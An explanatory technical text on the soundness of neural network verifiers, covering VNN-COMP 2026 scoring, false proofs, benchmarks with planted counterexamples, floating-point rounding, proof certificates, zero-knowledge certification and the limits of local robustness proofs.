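Probably few of Agate's penalties were for false proofs. Its developer reported a last-minute bug that made the tool output invalid counterexamples. On safeNLP, 662 properties are false and Agate received 661 penalties, which fits that explanation. NeuralSAT lost 12,900 points for 86 errors on the same benchmark, more than the 9,630 it earned for 963 correct answers, so its score there fell to 0.

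### Why disagreement reveals only some errors

For most benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the organisers detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property. Otherwise, the false proof earns full points.

SobolBox shows how much this check can miss. It samples inputs, searches for the extremes of the outputs, and reports "proved" if the range it finds contains no violation. The search can miss the true extremes, and its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, 115 of them on ACAS Xu, and recorded only two incorrect results. None of the 204 is actually a proof, although most of the properties probably hold.

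A more serious case occurred in 2023, when the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark. The participants could find no violations in the benchmark, so no tool could refute the proofs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the results later turned out to be unsound. The 2026 version of the vision transformer benchmark has the same weakness.

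Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence if they share code. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT all use the commercial solver Gurobi for some problems, so an error in that solver could affect all three.

Some benchmarks include properties that are known to be false. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances, for example, have counterexamples that an attack can find. But most verifiers run an attack first, so they return "violated" for these instances before their bounding code runs. To test that code, a benchmark needs false properties whose counterexamples are very hard to find.

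### Benchmarks with known answers

One solution is to build the network from a problem whose answer is known. The SAT ReLU benchmark does this with networks that encode logical formulas, 50 that have a solution and 50 that have none. Whether the formula has a solution determines the correct verdict. CORA proved all 50 true properties and found 49 of the 50 violations.

Zhou and colleagues instead trained ordinary kinds of networks to contain hidden counterexamples. For each chosen input x0, they picked a random point near a corner of the surrounding box, with every coordinate at least 98% of the way to the edge. They then trained the network with two goals:

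- At the chosen point, a wrong class should win, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier for an attack to find.
- Everywhere else in the box, the network should resist attacks. Training used the 300 most recent attack results for each input, because training on only the newest one tended to undo earlier progress.

Half of the inputs had no planted counterexample, so a developer could not assume that every property was false. After training, the researchers ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the hidden points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly.

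The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers. On one network with average pooling, which replaces each block of neighbouring values with their average, nine properties were false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly verified all nine when they split neurons. When they split inputs, α,β-CROWN wrongly verified six and NeuralSAT three.

Both tools had the same bug because they computed their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. The library treated pooling blocks as if they never overlapped or had gaps between them. When a layer's blocks did, auto_LiRPA returned invalid bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after the researchers shared the test cases.

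The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 19 of 20 false properties of transformers and all ten false properties of one tanh network. Its developers suspected its interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither supported the transformers.

Passing this test is limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because a benchmark can reveal a bug only if its networks trigger that bug. No tool gave a false proof on the plain fully connected networks or on the ReLU networks without pooling. The errors occurred with less common layers and activations, on which verifiers have been tested less.

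In 2026, VNN-COMP used a newer version with 60 properties of two networks. α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and one incorrectly, its only error in the main track. Vibecheck answered 53 correctly and none incorrectly, and it scored higher, 100 to 83, because of the penalty for incorrect answers.

Another kind of test checks the verifier's internal calculations. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the network's values lie within the verifier's bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug even if the final verdict is right. This test also depends on the samples, and ACT still gave ten incorrect results.

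### Counterexamples near the boundary

A reported violation is easy to check unless the output lies almost exactly on the boundary between allowed and forbidden. Computers round differently, so the target class may narrowly win in the verifier's calculation but narrowly lose in the organisers' software.

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it missed the required conditions by no more than a small tolerance. But a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the input region, and a property can hold on the original region and fail on the larger one. One tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could therefore both count as correct.

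Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the stated limits. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and compare the outputs with the property:

| Outputs at the reported input | Points for the tool | Effect on tools that report "proved" |
|---|---|---|
| Violate the property exactly | 10 | Penalty |
| Miss a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | None |
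| Miss it by more | −150 | None |

For example, suppose A's score in the two-input network were 2.00005 instead of 2.6. B never scores more than 2, so the property holds with a margin of 0.00005. A tool that reports the input (1, 0) as a violation is off by less than 0.0001, so it gets 10 points, the same as a tool that proves the property. The rule avoids penalising tools for tiny numerical differences, but it can also reward two contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues call it a compromise, since the organisers' own run of the network is rounded too.

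### Rounding inside the verifier

Most verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of significant digits: about seven decimal digits in the common 32-bit format and about 16 in the 64-bit format. Every calculation rounds its result to a number the format can store, and this rounding can make a bound invalid.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and a verifier adds the lower limits 1.23 and 0.0456. The exact sum is 1.2756. Rounding to the nearest stored number gives 1.28, which is too high for a lower limit, because the true value could be 1.2756.

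Outward rounding prevents this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so the verifier would store 1.27 as the lower limit. The interval becomes slightly wider at each step, but it always contains the exact result. Methods that use linear formulas need the same care, because rounding affects the formulas' coefficients as well as their final values.

Not every tool offers this protection in every mode. PyRAT can use a graphics processor for speed, but its developers' claim that it is sound with respect to floating-point rounding is about ordinary processors. Verifiers that rely on an optimisation solver also depend on the solver's arithmetic, and *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that such solvers may use heuristics that break soundness.

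### The deployed network is a different function

Outward rounding guarantees that the bounds hold for the exact mathematical network, but users run a rounded version of it. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that verifiers therefore analyze the wrong network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the difference between the two networks the "implementation gap".

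The main difficulty is that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. The 32-bit format can store 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the number between them. Adding the same three numbers in two orders therefore gives two results:

```
(16,777,216 + 1) - 16,777,216  =  16,777,216 - 16,777,216  =  0
(16,777,216 - 16,777,216) + 1  =  0 + 1                    =  1
```

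The exact sum is 1. A verifier that adds in the first order with outward rounding gets the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218 after the first step and from 0 to 2 at the end, which contains both possible results. If it adds in the second order, every step is exact and the interval contains only 1. This interval correctly bounds the mathematical sum, but it excludes the 0 that a deployed network returns when it adds in the first order.

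Every neuron computes a sum, so the same problem can arise anywhere in a network. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change between runs. The paper proves that neither intervals nor the more precise methods based on linear formulas and zonotopes are guaranteed to cover every result a deployed network can return. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds.

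An ordinary network's deployed behaviour usually differs only slightly from its mathematical behaviour. In the two-input network, rounding changes the scores by less than a millionth, which cannot overturn a margin of 0.6. A proof with a margin of 0.000001 deserves much less trust. Even a large margin is not a complete defence, because the researchers showed that someone can deliberately build a network in which the two behaviours differ greatly. None of the verifiers they tested detected every such network.

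There are three possible replies:

- **Fixed-point arithmetic.** The deployed network stores every number as a whole multiple of a small step, such as 1/65,536. Additions are then exact unless a number grows too large to store, so their order does not matter. Multiplications still need rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can include.
- **A fixed order.** If the deployed network always adds in the same known order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Interval bounds are then valid for the deployed network. The proof applies only to that setup, so a new processor or library version may require a new proof.
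- **Bounds for every order.** The verifier finds the smallest and largest results that any order can give. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find these extremes, and the researchers suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

A cruder version of the last reply uses a general limit on rounding error instead of searching for the extremes. For a sum of n numbers added in any order, a standard result limits the error to about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 0.00000006 for the 32-bit format. In the example, this limit is about 4, so the verifier would report the range from −3 to 5. For a neuron that adds 1,000 numbers of size 1, the limit is about 0.06. These limits could become very loose over many layers.

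### Proofs that a small program can check

A complete verifier is a large program, and proving that it has no bugs is usually infeasible. Instead, the verifier can produce a certificate for each "proved" verdict, and a separate, much simpler program can check the certificate. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such certificates for verifiers that split neurons and solve linear programs. The certificate is a tree that records every split. At each leaf, the remaining linear constraints contradict each other, and a list of multipliers proves the contradiction.

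In the two-input network, a violation requires h1 + h2 to be at least 2.6. In the case where both neurons are on, the certificate multiplies four constraints and adds them up:

```
1 · (h1 + h2 ≥ 2.6)
1 · (h1 = x1 + x2)
1 · (h2 = x1 - x2)
2 · (x1 ≤ 1)
-----------------------
result:   2.6 ≤ 2
```

The result is false, so no input in this case violates the property. The multipliers 1, 1, 1 and 2 are the certificate for this case. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them requires a sophisticated solver. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist for any set of linear constraints that has no solution.

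The other cases need an extra fact, such as h2 ≤ 2, which follows from z2 ≤ 2 and the definition of ReLU. Verifiers derive many such facts, called lemmas, and each lemma in the certificate needs its own proof.

If a rounding error led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at that point in the tree and the user gets a warning. The warning means that the certificate does not prove the property, which may still be true.

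### Size and checking time

According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one list of multipliers grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the fractions. An ACAS Xu network has roughly one such entry for each of its 13,000 weights. Checking a tree with 37,000 splits, the average for Reluplex on property 1, would then take about half a billion multiplications, plus those for the lemmas.

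But the number of cases can grow exponentially, and so can the certificate. Certificates are also large because verifiers record lemmas before it is clear which ones the proof will need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works backwards from each contradiction, keeping the lemmas used to derive it and the lemmas those depend on, and deleting the rest. A further step looks for dependencies that the proof can do without. Across several benchmarks, the paper's best method cut average certificate size by 37 to 82% and checking time by 30 to 88%, while adding 7 to 20% to verification time.

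*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a different way to shorten certificates, which is to split the proof into two parts. One proves the property for a smaller, simplified network, and the other proves that the simplified network's outputs cover those of the original. The paper describes this as work in progress.

### Who checks the checker?

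With certificates, users need to trust the checker instead of the verifier. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues that a checker should meet higher standards than the verifier and ideally be proved sound.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a checker for Marabou's certificates written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The checker computes with exact numbers and is designed so that its correctness can be formally proved, although the proof was unfinished when the paper appeared. It is slower than the C++ version. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also uses exact fractions, so that a certificate can be checked without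 trusting the solver that produced it.

A certificate proves only that the listed constraints contradict each other. If the verifier misread the network, as auto_LiRPA did with average pooling, the constraints may describe a different network, and the checker could accept a valid proof about that network. The checker can catch such an error only if it derives the constraints from the network file independently. Exact certificates also don't cover differences between the mathematical network and its implementation, because they concern only the former.

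VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates for "proved" verdicts, but Ladner and colleagues name such a requirement as a long-term goal. The requirement would end the practice of accepting a "proved" verdict because nobody can refute it.

### Certifying a network without revealing it

An ordinary verifier or checker needs the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. The company could instead prove that its network is robust or fair with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, in this case the weights.

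Rounding is a bigger problem in zero-knowledge verification than in ordinary verification. Zero-knowledge proofs typically compute in a finite field, a number system with finitely many whole-number elements, so they have to approximate fractions with fixed-point numbers and lose more precision. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier protocols did not account for this loss, so they could certify a property that does not hold.

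The Azkaban system uses interval arithmetic designed to remain sound in a finite field, with special procedures for weighted sums and division. It supports fully connected and convolutional networks. For individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar results, it produces proofs up to 100 times as fast as the best earlier system. Its developers believe it is also the first system for certifying robustness in zero knowledge. Because it relies on intervals, its bounds are loose on networks that were not trained for interval analysis. A customer also needs assurance that the company runs the network it certified.

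### What local robustness leaves out

A local robustness proof for an image usually covers only small changes to each pixel's brightness, but many harmless-looking changes are much larger by that measure. For example, moving a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white. That is a change of 255 brightness steps, so a proof for changes of up to eight steps does not cover it.

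Enlarging the region until it includes every small shift or rotation does not work, because it would include unrecognisable images long before then. If every pixel may change by half the brightness range, any image can become uniformly grey. The regions around a cat image and a dog image then both contain the same grey image, and no classifier can give it both labels.

Proving that a network is robust also does not prove that it is accurate. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. Each proof covers the region around one image, so a new image needs a new proof. The certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how often such proofs would succeed on similar images.

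Some benchmarks describe more realistic changes. One uses an image generator, as the taxiing benchmark does, and the generator's inputs control how far a handwritten digit is slanted. Six tools solved all 72 instances in 2026, proving 64 and finding violations in the other eight. The proofs again cover only images that the generator can produce.

The output requirement can also be too weak. In the competition's object detection benchmark, the property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, but a detector could satisfy them while also reporting objects that are not there.

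For controllers, a property can sometimes cover every state of the system instead of small regions around examples. The cersyve benchmark contains networks that classify the states of a system as safe or unsafe. The verifier must prove that all states classified as safe satisfy the safety limits and that the system never leaves this set of states once it is inside. Three tools solved all 12 instances, but the systems have only two to six state variables, and the proofs assume that the model of the system's motion is correct.
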